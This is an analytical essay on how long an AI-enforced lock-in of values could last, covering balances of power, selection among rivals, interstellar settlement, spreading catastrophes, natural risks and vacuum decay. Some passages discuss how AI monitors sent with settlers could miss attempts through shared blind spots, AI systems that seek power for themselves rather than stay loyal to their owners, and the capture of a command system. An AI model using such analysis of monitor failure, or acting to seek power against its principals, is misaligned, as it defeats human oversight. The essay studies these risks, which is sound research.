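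The main threat to defence dominance is a new invention. Suppose that 20 important military inventions remain, and each has a 10% chance of giving attackers the advantage. The chance that none of them will is about 12%. This figure is the same whether AI compresses the work into 20 years or spreads it over 2,000, because it depends on the number of inventions rather than the time they take. Once nothing important remained to invent, the existing balance might last indefinitely. A country could still lose its independence during the transition, even if defence was dominant at the end.

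Defence dominance also doesn't prevent a country from selling its territory, adopting a neighbour's ideas, or having a revolution. A balance of power could preserve every member's values only if each member were internally stable.

### Selection among rivals

Rivals can change the balance of values without ever fighting. Suppose two factions both invest their wealth and earn the same return, but one spends slightly more each year on things it enjoys. The thriftier faction's wealth then grows a little faster. If the gap in growth rates is s per year, the ratio of its wealth to the other faction's changes like this:

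ratio after t years = starting ratio × exp(st)

With a gap of 0.1% a year, the ratio grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 1,000 years and 22,000 in 10,000 years. A faction that started with 1% of the world's wealth would have about 2.7% after 1,000 years, half after about 4,600, and more than 99% after 10,000, even if nobody noticed its advantage or intended the result.

This lasts only as long as growth does. For the ratio to rise 22,000-fold while the slower faction stays the same size, the faster one must grow 22,000-fold. On Earth it would eventually run out of land, energy or materials. After that it could gain only by taking resources from others or persuading them to sell. If defence were dominant and nobody wanted to sell, the shares would stop changing. If a gap of 0.1% a year closed after 500 years, the ratio would have risen by only about 65%.

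The size of the gap depends on how much a faction's values affect its success. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if AI systems could pursue power equally well whatever their final goals, one set of values would have little tendency to outcompete another. A government devoted to art could have as good an army as a government devoted to conquest. But it would still have to pay for the art, so some gap might remain.

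Selection could also happen inside a dominant institution if some AI systems were better than others at getting themselves copied. Finnveden and colleagues compare this to the evolution of diseases, which depends on copying errors. Error correction and frequent resets would remove most of the resulting variation, and supervisors could look for any fault that seemed to be spreading.

### Whether competition has to shape values

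*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Robin Hanson's reply to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, describes two routes to lock-in. A single power might take over the world and impose its values, or competition among many powers in a stable environment might gradually favour whichever values help their holders most. On the second route, the powers' original values would disappear, but the world would still settle on a narrow set of values.

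Hanson doubts that AI would make the first route likely. He argues that an AI system that never dies will not necessarily keep its values or defeat its competitors. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change greatly. Software can be copied forever, but it decays as the systems around it change. He thinks a takeover would require one AI system to improve so fast that it soon surpassed all of humanity combined, which he considers unlikely.

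His examples are a useful warning against assuming that immortality brings stability. They are weaker evidence about an order designed to keep its values, because no firm or city could consult an unchanged copy of its founders. The major powers could also create a dominant institution by agreement, without a takeover by one fast-improving system.

MacAskill's book proposes rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, and a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible. It acknowledges that, paradoxically, people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. Hanson's stronger point in reply is that any authority powerful enough to limit competition among nations could itself impose its values on everyone. He expects values to converge much faster under such an authority than under competition. If he is right, the policy that best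 protects weak factions from being outgrown would increase the risk that someone captures the authority protecting them.

Christiano looks for a way to let competition continue without letting it decide what people value. If Alice and Bob paused competition to think about what they want, they would have to pause economic development as well as war. Instead, each could have loyal AI systems earn money, fight if necessary, and keep their owner safe. Alice and Bob could reflect in their own time, then tell the AI systems how to use what the systems had gained. If the AI systems were not loyal, competition would favour those that sought power for themselves, and their owners would end up competing with them.

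Separating competition from reflection would remove much of the pressure on values, but some factions would still spend while others saved. Christiano acknowledges that persuasion is also hard to separate from reflection. People learn by talking to others, but a rival could use the same conversations to manipulate them.

Christiano also sees a drawback to ending competition, which currently limits how much power people can keep if they reason badly. Without it, they could devote enormous resources to projects that nobody would like on reflection. Wei Dai replied that good habits of reasoning may have spread largely because societies that lacked them lost out. He suggested that without that pressure, those habits could drift at random, as fashions in clothing do. Christiano saw little evidence of permanent decline on this scale. If Dai is right, a world government that eliminated its rivals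 would lower its risk of defeat but increase its risk of value drift.

### A low and a high rate for each arrangement

There is no record of an AI-run order, so the rates below are illustrations. For one dominant power, each rate is the sum of the rates for five causes: a split, capture of the command system, a technology that removes the power's lead, secession, and a failure of shared software. For the low rate, each cause has a 1 in 50 million chance per year of ending the order, and for the high rate, a 1 in 25,000 chance. Secession counts only when none of the other four caused it.

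The rates for several powers assume five countries, which form ten pairs. Each pair has either a 1 in 10 million or a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a conflict that destroys the arrangement. With ten countries there would be 45 pairs, so the total risk would be 4.5 times as high if the risk per pair stayed the same.

| | One dominant power | Five powers |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions behind the low rate | Nobody can easily capture the command system, and healthy software can always restore faulty software | Invention has stopped, and defence is far cheaper than attack in every field |
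| Low yearly rate | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Chance of lasting a million years at the low rate | 90% | 37% |
| Assumptions behind the high rate | A few people control the army, and all its machines share the same software | New weapons keep appearing, and countries cannot verify that others obey the treaties |
| High yearly rate | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Time by which it has an even chance of ending at the high rate | About 3,500 years | About 700 years |

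If the low and high rates are equally likely, one dominant power has about a 45% chance of lasting a million years, and five powers have about an 18% chance. But five powers could be more likely to last than one. Five well-defended countries with different software would have no single command system for a usurper to steal, and a fault in one might leave the other four unharmed. If that kept the risk for each pair to 1 in a billion per year, the total for all ten pairs would be 1 in 100 million per year, a tenth of the low rate for one dominant power.

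A conflict that destroyed the arrangement would not always end a lock-in of values. If the five countries already shared most of their values, the winner might preserve everything that mattered to the founders. Suppose only one such conflict in five brought new values to power. At the high rate, the five-power arrangement would have an even chance of ending within about 700 years, but the shared values would have an even chance of lasting about 3,500 years. The winner might also become a dominant institution, with a lower yearly risk of ending than the arrangement it destroyed.

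## Estimating the effect of expansion into space

An order that settled other stars would soon include places it could not govern from home. The nearest star to the Sun is about four light-years away, so a government on Earth would wait more than eight years for a reply to any message it sent there. The far edge of the Milky Way is about 75,000 to 130,000 light-years away, depending on where astronomers draw the edge. If a settlement there rebelled, Earth's response could arrive 260,000 years later, which is almost as long as our species has existed.

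A distant settlement (a self-sufficient colony) would therefore have to govern itself. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković treats communication delays of minutes or hours within the solar system as trivial. He compares delays of years or decades among nearby stars to those in ancient empires, and thinks distance becomes a serious obstacle only when messages take thousands of years.

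Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an order could stay well below that limit. If its only aim was to outlive the Earth, it could occupy only a few neighbouring star systems. But anyone who left without permission could then build a civilisation that grew into a threat, unless the order already controlled every star within reach.

The choice between staying close and spreading everywhere could come early. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AI system and tiny robots to build an industrial base and a radio telescope for receiving further instructions.

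### Selection for the fastest settlers

If nobody controls the expansion, the values that reach the most distant stars may simply be those that help settlers to travel fast. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models how this could happen. Spacecraft, which he calls seeds, land at stars, build colonies and launch more seeds. He assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, that colonists' values differ or can change, and that each colony chooses its own strategy. At the leading edge, where every star is still empty, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

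G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the amount of resources the colony has built up when it launches, C is the amount needed for one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey.

If G were above 1 at the leading edge, some colonies could launch a little sooner, with fewer resources, and still leave enough descendants to keep going. Those descendants would become the new leading edge. This would continue until G fell to 1, when travelling any faster would make the line die out. A colony that could build a million seeds would send them on journeys so dangerous that, on average, only one survived. Colonists would use most of the resources they found to reach the next star.

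A locked-in order that expanded in this way would lose its founders' values at the frontier, unless those values favoured speed. A lineage that travelled only 1% faster than the rest would be ten light-years ahead after 1,000 light-years, and could claim the next star before the others arrived.

Hanson acknowledges that other assumptions would also be reasonable, and a locked-in order would try to make his false. Hanson (2008) writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the settlers' behaviour depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A world government that equipped every expedition could coordinate them all, but it would have to start before any settlers got away. In a 1998 mailing-list message, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch escaped colonists would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. In the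 same exchange, Wei Dai agreed that the enforcers would have to be colonists in the same area. The order would therefore need loyal settlers at the frontier.

Finnveden and colleagues think wide settlement is compatible with lock-in if each expedition has stable values, and they cite a similar 2012 argument by Shulman. Error correction can protect a record of the founders' values over long distances as well as long times. If two branches developed different ways of pursuing the same goals and later met, they could settle the difference by a procedure that both had kept unchanged since they separated.

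Carrying the record would barely slow a spacecraft. If the extra storage reduced its speed by one part in a trillion, it would arrive about three seconds late after a journey of 100,000 years. An order with aims beyond expansion could also postpone them, racing to claim empty stars first and using those stars for its other aims once there were no more to claim. It would need AI systems that could put off those aims and still switch to them later.

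The number of stops also matters, because every new colony is a handover. Crossing 100,000 light-years in hops of ten light-years takes 10,000 generations of colonies. With the earlier illustrative risk of 1 in 10,000 per handover, only about 37% of lineages would reach the other side with their values intact, and selection could then favour the fastest of the lineages whose values had changed. Hops of 10,000 light-years would take only ten generations, and 99.9% of lineages would keep their values. *Space races* similarly contrasts Hanson's model, which has short hops and many generations, with a model of long-range settlement that has few generations. However, the long-range model is not optimised for speed, so competition among the settlers could still push them towards a different strategy.

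### Whether star systems would fight

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that expansion would lead to war. In Ćirković's summary of the argument, people who spread through space would become many different species, each with its own politics and religion. Their civilisations would either be fighting their neighbours or living in "perpetual anxiety" about them.

Ćirković replies that aggression and territorial feeling are products of natural selection, which digital minds would leave behind. This seems inconsistent with another part of his paper, where he expects that a species devoted to making spaceships would easily defeat one devoted to making paperclips, and would fill the universe with its own values. That is also selection, and it would act on digital minds as well as on animals.

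His military argument is more convincing. An attacker would have to carry everything across light-years, while the defenders would have a whole star system's resources and could see the attack coming. Defenders who were losing could destroy whatever the attacker had come to take. Plunder would also make little sense while billions of undefended stars were available. He allows for two exceptions, a huge gap in technology and a movement fanatical enough to ignore the odds. But he thinks fanatics would find it easier to spread their beliefs by radio than by war, and he expects resistance to harmful ideas to improve.

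Torres also worries about weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least ten million years and more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns would release. This is a good objection to a single enormous bomb, but not to a weapon that spreads by itself, such as a machine that copies itself at every star it reaches and uses that star's energy to attack the next.

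MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first could hold them indefinitely. Letting groups keep whatever they claim first would permanently preserve the power of those strongest at the time of settlement, and an auction would do the same for the richest. Owners might later sell or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. Easy defence would protect a locked-in order only if that order had settled nearly everything itself, because if ten factions had each taken a tenth of the galaxy, it would preserve ten sets of values.

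### When one settlement falls away

Many failures, such as drift in a settlement's AI systems or a quarrel among its rulers, would not spread to settlements around other stars. The ecologist Richard Levins published a model in 1969 that fits this case, although he designed it for insect pests that die out in one field and return from another.

Let p be the share of settlements that are loyal, meaning that they still hold the order's original values. Each loyal settlement has a chance e per year of falling away. Each one also wins back others, at a rate c per year when nearly all the rest are disloyal, and more slowly when few remain to win back. The loyal share then changes at the rate

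dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − ep

It stops changing when gains equal losses, which happens at

p = 1 − e/c

With e at 1 in 10,000 per year and c at 1 in 1,000, the loyal share settles at 90%. Some settlements would always be in revolt, but the order as a whole would survive. If c fell below e, the loyal share would shrink to zero.

Easily defended star systems would lower e by keeping attackers out, but they would also lower c, because a settlement that had left would be harder to retake. If the order could win back none, and e stayed at 1 in 10,000, half the settlements would have left after about 6,900 years. Defence therefore helps an order whose main danger is invasion, but if the main danger is drift inside each settlement, it makes the losses irreversible.

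The model leaves out two complications. First, disloyal settlements might win over loyal ones, in which case c would be the difference between the two conversion rates. If rebels converted others at 95% of the order's rate, the difference in the example would be 1 in 20,000, too low to offset the losses. Second, the model assumes that every settlement can reach every other equally easily. Real settlements could help only their neighbours, so a large disloyal region might survive even if the order could easily retake an isolated rebel settlement.

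The rate of ending depends heavily on what counts as the end. *AGI and Lock-in* uses a strict definition, under which global value lock-in would end when the first powerful settlement left. With 1,000 settlements and e at 1 in 10,000 per year, the first departure would take about ten years on average. It seems more useful to count the order as continuing while most of its settlements remain loyal.

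If survival anywhere is enough, an order needs relatively few backups to protect it against local failures. In a comment on JordanStone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post, Toby Ord points out that the number of backups has to grow only logarithmically with time to give some chance of surviving forever. Suppose each settlement has a 10% chance of failing in any century, and a single survivor can restore the rest. Suppose also that the number of settlements grows logarithmically, from two in the order's tenth century to 12 in its millionth and 20 in its ten-billionth. From the tenth century on, the order would have about a 90% chance of never losing them all.

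### When one settlement can destroy the rest

Backups do not help against a failure that spreads. If any one of N settlements can start a catastrophe that destroys all the others, and each has a chance h per year of doing so, the total rate is

r = N × h

The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If an order settled 100 billion of them and wanted to keep the total below one in a billion per year, h would have to be below 1 in 10²⁰. Ord makes a similar calculation per century. He thinks humanity might reduce its existential risk to 1% per century without great difficulty, but if 100 billion settlements shared that 1%, each could contribute at most 1 in 10 trillion. He adds that only the actual chance has to be this small, and nobody needs to be that certain that it is.

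The total risk would rise as the order expanded. If settlers move outwards in every direction at a constant speed, the number of settlements grows as the cube of time, so N = kt³ for some constant k. The summed hazard is then

H(t) = ∫ h × kt³ dt = hkt⁴/4

Each time the age of the expansion doubles, the summed hazard grows 16-fold. At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers would reach about 260,000 stars in the first 2,500 years. If h were about 4 in a billion per year, they would have an even chance of lasting that long without a catastrophe. Their chance of lasting 5,000 years would be one half to the 16th power, or about 1 in 65,000.

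This cubic growth would not last. The Milky Way is a fairly thin disc, so after some thousands of years settlers would mostly be spreading along the disc, and N would grow only as the square of time. N would stop growing once the galaxy was full, unless they went on to other galaxies. While the cubic growth lasted, h would have to fall faster than 1/t⁴ to keep the summed hazard on course for a finite limit. If everyone stayed on one planet, a much slower fall would be enough. In a simple model of Ord's, even a seventh settlement adds more risk than it removes, though this result depends on numbers he chose only as an example.

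### The case that catastrophe is nearly certain

JordanStone argues that a civilisation spread across the galaxy would almost certainly destroy itself. Settlements would be too far apart to govern together, each would have advanced technology, and any one of them could destroy the whole civilisation, by mistake or on purpose. Given enough settlements and enough time, even a tiny chance per settlement makes this almost certain. JordanStone thinks the most likely motive for doing it on purpose would be to stop suffering on a huge scale.

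The post lists ten kinds of catastrophe and guesses, for each, how likely the danger is to be real and how likely it would be to end a galactic civilisation if it happened. Lukas Finnveden replied in the comments to each item.

| Danger | Is it possible? | Would it end a galactic civilisation? | Finnveden's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying machines | 100% | 75% | An advanced civilisation could probably find and destroy them in time |
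| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% | Does not know much about it |
| Vacuum decay, a change in physics that spreads at the speed of light | 50% | 100% | Less likely to be something people could cause, but possibly still serious |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | Does not know much about it |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | Does not know much about it, but 50% seems high |
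| Altered laws of physics | 10% | 100% | Does not know much about it |
| Contact with other universes | 10% | 100% | Does not know much about it |
| Social collapse or loss of values | 10% | 100% | Worrying, but would not necessarily spread |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% | Defence probably beats attack |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | Defence probably beats attack |

JordanStone calls these figures guesses and suspects that the list covers less than half of the real dangers. Multiplying the two guesses in each row gives the chance that the danger is both real and fatal. If the dangers were independent, the chance that at least one is both real and fatal would be about 99.6%.

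That figure depends heavily on the rows Finnveden disputes. Without self-copying machines, social collapse, superintelligence and aliens, it falls to about 71%. JordanStone also says that a conservative estimate for the speculative physics would be nearer 1% than 10%. If every remaining danger except vacuum decay had a 1% chance of being possible, and there were a 10% chance that people could cause vacuum decay, the total would be about 14%. The 10% for vacuum decay is only an illustration, but on these figures it is much more likely than not that no settler could destroy the galaxy by any method on the list.

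JordanStone and Finnveden disagree about whether advanced technology could trigger vacuum decay. JordanStone reasons that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden replies that physics could allow a more stable vacuum even if nobody could ever reach it. Similarly, we can predict how a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms would behave, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter.

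They also disagree about war. JordanStone thinks that with unlimited technology, attackers always win eventually, because a self-copying probe could study any defence and redesign itself to overcome it. Finnveden points out that destroying a distant target requires a very narrow beam or a very precisely aimed projectile, and the target can move unpredictably. An attacker ten light-years away sees where the target was ten years ago, and a laser beam takes another ten years to arrive. This argument doesn't apply to planets, which can't move out of the way. Finnveden says it is only one argument, and puts the chance that attack has the advantage at less than 50%.

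Even if some danger is real, it doesn't follow that disaster is nearly certain, because JordanStone's argument assumes that the chance of disaster per settlement stays roughly constant. Finnveden expects interstellar settlement to be slow and difficult enough for very capable AI systems to arrive first and work out how to prevent such disasters. JordanStone later explained that "probably" in the title meant a chance of just over 50%.

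### Sending the safeguards along

Another commenter, Buck, proposed that AI monitors could travel with the settlers and stop them from doing anything forbidden. Suppose that each year one settlement in a million tries something that could destroy the galaxy, and that the monitors miss one attempt in a million. Each settlement then has a 1 in a trillion chance per year of causing a catastrophe, so 100 billion settlements would cause one about every ten years. To bring the total risk below one in a billion per year, the monitors would have to miss fewer than one attempt in 100 trillion.

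This calculation assumes that misses are independent. If every settlement had an identical monitor and the same few methods of destruction, the monitors would tend to catch all the attempts or miss the same ones. Suppose the design had a 1% chance of having a fatal blind spot and otherwise never failed. The order would then have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, whether it settled a hundred stars or 100 billion. Shared flaws weaken a panel of judges, but when a miss on any one world is fatal, sharing a monitor design is partly an advantage because it gives the order fewer independent chances to fail.

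The monitors would have to stay identical, though. A settlement that repaired or retrained its monitor would gradually create a new design with its own blind spots. And settlements with different histories would put the same design in different situations, some of which might expose a rare flaw.

Ord suggests reducing the number of settlements that could do any harm. Some might contain only machines that collect energy. In others, people might live contentedly with simple technology, or in virtual worlds from which they could not affect the outside world. If only 1,000 of 100 billion settlements could start a spreading catastrophe, h would need to be below 1 in a trillion per year rather than 1 in 10²⁰ to keep the total annual risk below 1 in a billion. Ord also doubts that doubling a star system's population would double its risk, because good governance could keep reckless citizens from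 making the whole system as dangerous as they are.

Some writers call this problem the vulnerable universe hypothesis. Settlers threaten everyone only if they are powerful, numerous and likely to make different choices, so an order could try to remove any one of these conditions. For example, if causing a catastrophe took the energy of many stars, the order could limit each settlement to the energy of one star. But the order would need an enforcer with more energy than that, and the enforcer could then cause the catastrophe itself. Several settlements might also secretly pool their energy.

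JordanStone thinks that a safe system of government would have to travel with or ahead of the settlers, resist every attempt to overthrow it, know every route to catastrophe, watch for all of them and have the power to intervene. JordanStone compares this to creating God and admits that it sounds authoritarian. Such a system would also closely resemble a successful AI-enabled lock-in. If JordanStone is right about the danger, civilisations that spread widely without such a system would tend to destroy themselves, and most of those that lasted would have locked in some rules before they left. A commenter, Aviel Parrack, hoped that those rules could be narrow, forbidding catastrophe and tyranny but letting later generations amend the definitions of both.

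The plan could survive an early launch. JordanStone cites the prediction site Metaculus, where the median forecast for the first interstellar mission carrying people is 2248. A ship that left at 1% of the speed of light would be one light-year away after a century, and a pursuer at half the speed of light could catch it in about two more years. Hanson's exponential cost applies to settlers who are already travelling as fast as anyone can.

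### Regions that move out of reach

Jelle Donders, also commenting on the post, suggested that settlers could escape a catastrophe by moving apart so fast that nothing could travel between them. Dan Keys pointed out that two spacecraft leaving the same place in opposite directions at 70% of the speed of light move apart at about 94% of it, not 140%, so a signal or a catastrophe could still pass from one to the other. A ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light with a lead of 1,000 light-years could stay ahead of a catastrophe spreading at the speed of light for 100,000 years. But it could not stop to settle anywhere, and everyone behind it would be lost.

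The expansion of the universe would eventually separate settlers in distant galaxies for good. The space between distant galaxies is growing at an accelerating rate, and beyond a certain distance it grows too fast for even light to cross. Keys wrote that spacecraft moving apart would lose contact after about 20 billion years, but that number came from an AI chatbot. Finnveden and colleagues cite a better-documented prediction by Ord (2021) that in about 150 billion years, travellers will be able to reach only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies, which gravity holds together. If a single institution dominated such a group of galaxies by then, no outsider could ever interfere with it again.

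Isolation would also keep catastrophes inside the group where they began. Suppose an order had spread to 1,000 groups of galaxies, and each group independently had a 1% chance of keeping the order's values for the next trillion years. The chance that at least one group would keep them would be about 99.996%. Any particular group would still have a 99% chance of losing those values, and no other group could help restore them.

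Lasting until then would be difficult. An order with 100 billion settlements would need h to be below about 5 in 10²³ per year to have an even chance of avoiding a spreading catastrophe for 150 billion years. Isolation would also leave the risk within each group, since a few dozen galaxies would still contain hundreds of billions of stars. Isolation matters most for an order that has already found some way to make its own settlements safe.

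### Rates for controlled and uncontrolled expansion

The rates in the table are illustrative and assume that a spreading catastrophe is physically possible. Under controlled expansion, the order allows only 100 settlements, close enough together to help one another. Under uncontrolled expansion, people settle 100 billion stars, and nobody can retake a settlement that falls away. The rates of falling away are the earlier low and high rates of drift, one in a billion and one in 10,000 per year.

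| | Controlled | Uncontrolled, stable values | Uncontrolled, unstable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlements that could destroy the rest | 100 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Yearly chance that each one does | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| Total yearly rate of spreading catastrophe | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of avoiding one for a million years | Over 99.999% | 90% | Effectively 0 |
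| Yearly chance that a settlement falls away | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Yearly rate of winning settlements back | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Loyal share after a million years, without a catastrophe | 90% | 99.9% | Effectively 0 |

If spreading catastrophes are impossible, the fourth row becomes 100% in every column, but the last row stays the same. An order with unstable values that expanded without control would still lose nearly all its settlements one by one. An order with stable values would need little control, except to stop the few settlements it lost from destroying the others.

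The figures in the controlled column also hold only if nobody leaves without permission. If the yearly chance of an unauthorised launch that the order could not catch were 1 in a million, controlled expansion would have an even chance of becoming uncontrolled within about 690,000 years. Such an escape is far more likely than a spreading catastrophe among the 100 settlements, so the escape rate would largely determine how long the arrangement lasted. The order could remove the temptation to leave by first claiming every reachable star with machines that gathered energy and could do little else. It would then have billions of outposts, few of them dangerous, and would depend on those machines staying as simple as they were designed to be.

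## Estimating natural catastrophes and contact with aliens

An asteroid, an exploding star or a more powerful alien civilisation could still end an order with stable values, no rivals and obedient settlements. Researchers have studied natural risks to humanity fairly carefully, and their estimates are a useful starting point for an order run by machines. Machines would be safer than people from some natural disasters and more exposed to others.

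### Natural risks to humans

Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. This is equivalent to a constant rate of about 1 in a million per year. The biggest contributors are asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, and non-engineered pandemics, if those count as natural.

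*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the natural extinction rate could be, given how long humans have already survived. This method also covers dangers nobody has thought of. It puts the age of our species, at least 200,000 years, into the survival formula used earlier, exp(−rt). If the rate were 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10%, so a rate above that is unlikely but quite possible.

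The bounds become stricter if the period of survival starts earlier.

| Starting point | Years survived | Rate that gives a 10% chance of surviving this long | Rate that gives a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| An older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
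| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Ord's estimate of 1 in a million per year is just below the strictest of the 10% bounds. But the bounds are upper limits, and the real rate could be far lower, because a species with no natural risk would also have survived for 200,000 years.

The bounds could also be too low, because only a species that survives long enough to develop science can calculate them. Suppose that developing science always takes exactly 200,000 years. Every scientist would then belong to a species at least that old, even if most species like ours died out much sooner, so we could learn nothing about the risk from our own long survival.

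Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this possibility with four models of how a species becomes able to study its own past. In the simplest, the ability has the same probability of appearing every year. If extinction is common, the few species that develop science before dying out must do so unusually early, so their scientists find that their species is young. For example, suppose species last 1,000 years on average and science normally takes a million years to appear. Any scientists would typically belong to a species only about 1,000 years old. Long survival is therefore good evidence of a low extinction rate, and correcting for the bias never doubles the bounds in this model.

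The bias becomes severe only if early science is almost impossible, as in the example with a fixed 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because most biological and cultural change involves some luck. For example, people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

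### What changes for machines

According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe could wipe out humanity only by killing almost everyone across the many environments where people live and leaving any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. An AI-run order would be harder to destroy. Pandemics do not infect hardware, and machines could run the order without people. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions become global disasters mainly by throwing up enough dust to block sunlight for years, which kills plants and then the animals that eat them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI civilisation could survive this on nuclear power or a few years of stored energy. They also expect future technology to make asteroids easy to detect and deflect.

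The regime might survive a disaster that defeated its purpose. If its constitution promised democracy and a pandemic killed every voter, the machines could still enforce election law. Whether the order had ended would depend on whether its founders cared about the rules or the people.

The order could recover from a local disaster by rebuilding from copies kept elsewhere, but it would need to duplicate more than its records. If a disaster destroyed the only factories that made computer chips, the order would last only until its existing hardware wore out.

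The remaining danger is an event that affects the whole planet at once. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected published estimates of how often some of these events happen.

| Event | Average interval |
|---|---|
| Eruption of about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material or more | 17,000 years in one estimate, 1.1 million in another |
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 years |
| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million years |
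| Flood basalt, a series of eruptions that covers a vast area in lava | 32 million years |
| Nearby supernova (exploding star) | 100 million years |
| Gamma-ray burst, an intense beam of radiation from a distant star | 170 million years |

Most of these events would probably not end an order that had prepared for them. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it. But if such eruptions happen once every 17,000 years, an order would have to survive about 59 of them to last a million years. For an even chance of surviving them all, its chance of collapse in each one would have to be below 1.2%.

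Much larger asteroids could melt the Earth's surface, but they are very rare. Even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit in the last 100 million years, did most of its global damage through the atmosphere. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts would harm life mainly by destroying ozone, which machines do not need. Rock would also shield any equipment underground.

Smaller disasters could still do harm indirectly. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that a government might mistake a minor asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. That would matter most in an order with several powers. A dominant institution might instead lose part of its surveillance system for a few years, which could give a hidden rival a chance to challenge it. An estimate of the risk from rivals may already include endings of this kind, so counting them here too could count them twice.

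Solar storms endanger machines more than people. During a storm, the Sun throws out charged particles and magnetic fields that can damage satellites and cause harmful currents in power grids. Early humans had no electronics to lose, so we can't infer from their survival how often the Sun produces a storm that could wreck an electronic civilisation. The order could keep shielded, disconnected spares underground, and a storm seems unlikely to destroy those too. But that judgement depends on engineering, and we can't use humanity's 200,000-year history of survival to support it. The same is true of any other natural hazard that harms machines but not people.

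### The Sun's deadline

The Sun is slowly growing brighter. Finnveden and colleagues report predictions that all complex life on Earth will die out in 1 to 2 billion years, and that the Sun will swallow the planet in 7 to 8 billion. Machines might tolerate the heat longer than animals could, but they could not survive the loss of the planet.

The Sun's threat to an Earth-bound order is a deadline, so a constant yearly rate would overstate the risk early on and understate it later. At a rate of 1 in a billion per year, the Sun would have a 0.1% chance of ending the order within its first million years, when the real chance is practically zero. The order would also have a 14% chance of lasting 2 billion years, by which time the Earth would probably be uninhabitable.

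It makes more sense to ask whether the order would leave Earth or intervene in time, perhaps with a vast project in space to keep the planet habitable. Someone who put the chance of this at 90% would multiply the order's chance of surviving past the deadline by 0.9. Finnveden and colleagues think that millions of years would be more than enough to reach other solar systems. The orders most likely to miss the deadline would be those that froze their technology too early or banned space settlement because they feared losing control of the settlers.

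### Vacuum decay

Empty space contains fields, and one of them, the Higgs field, has the same non-zero value everywhere. At that value, the field's energy is at a low point. The vacuum is stable unless a lower point exists, in which case we live in a false vacuum, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. The ball cannot roll over the rim of the hollow, but quantum mechanics gives the field a tiny chance of passing through the barrier to the lower point. *Vacuum stability in Geometric Trinity of Gravity* (2026) describes a process in which a quantum fluctuation creates a bubble of lower-energy vacuum inside the false one. The bubble expands at essentially the speed of light, according to *Spontaneous symmetry breaking, gauge hierarchy and electroweak vacuum metastability* (2024). A locked-in order would have no warning, because light from the bubble would arrive at almost the same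 moment as the bubble.

*Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2017) estimates how long our vacuum would last under the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics. The best estimate is 10¹⁶¹ years, with 95% confidence that it is above 10⁶⁵. Even at 10⁶⁵ years, the chance of decay within a trillion years would be about 1 in 10⁵³.

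The two figures are so far apart because of small uncertainties in the mass of the top quark, in the strength of the strong nuclear force, and in part of the calculation. The measured values lie close to the boundary between a stable vacuum and a metastable one. Andreassen and colleagues say physicists would have to know the quark's mass to within about 0.15%, or the force's strength to within about 0.2%, to rule out a fully stable vacuum with high confidence. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives current uncertainties of about 0.4% for the mass and 0.8% for the force's strength.

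A larger doubt is whether the Standard Model still holds at the extremely high energies that matter for vacuum decay. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) reports a survey of 20 experts, 14 of whom wrote that the model predicts a metastable vacuum but is probably wrong or likely to change, especially at such energies. New particles could make the vacuum stable. They could also create other lower-energy states for it to decay into, as *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) explains for one proposed extension of the model.

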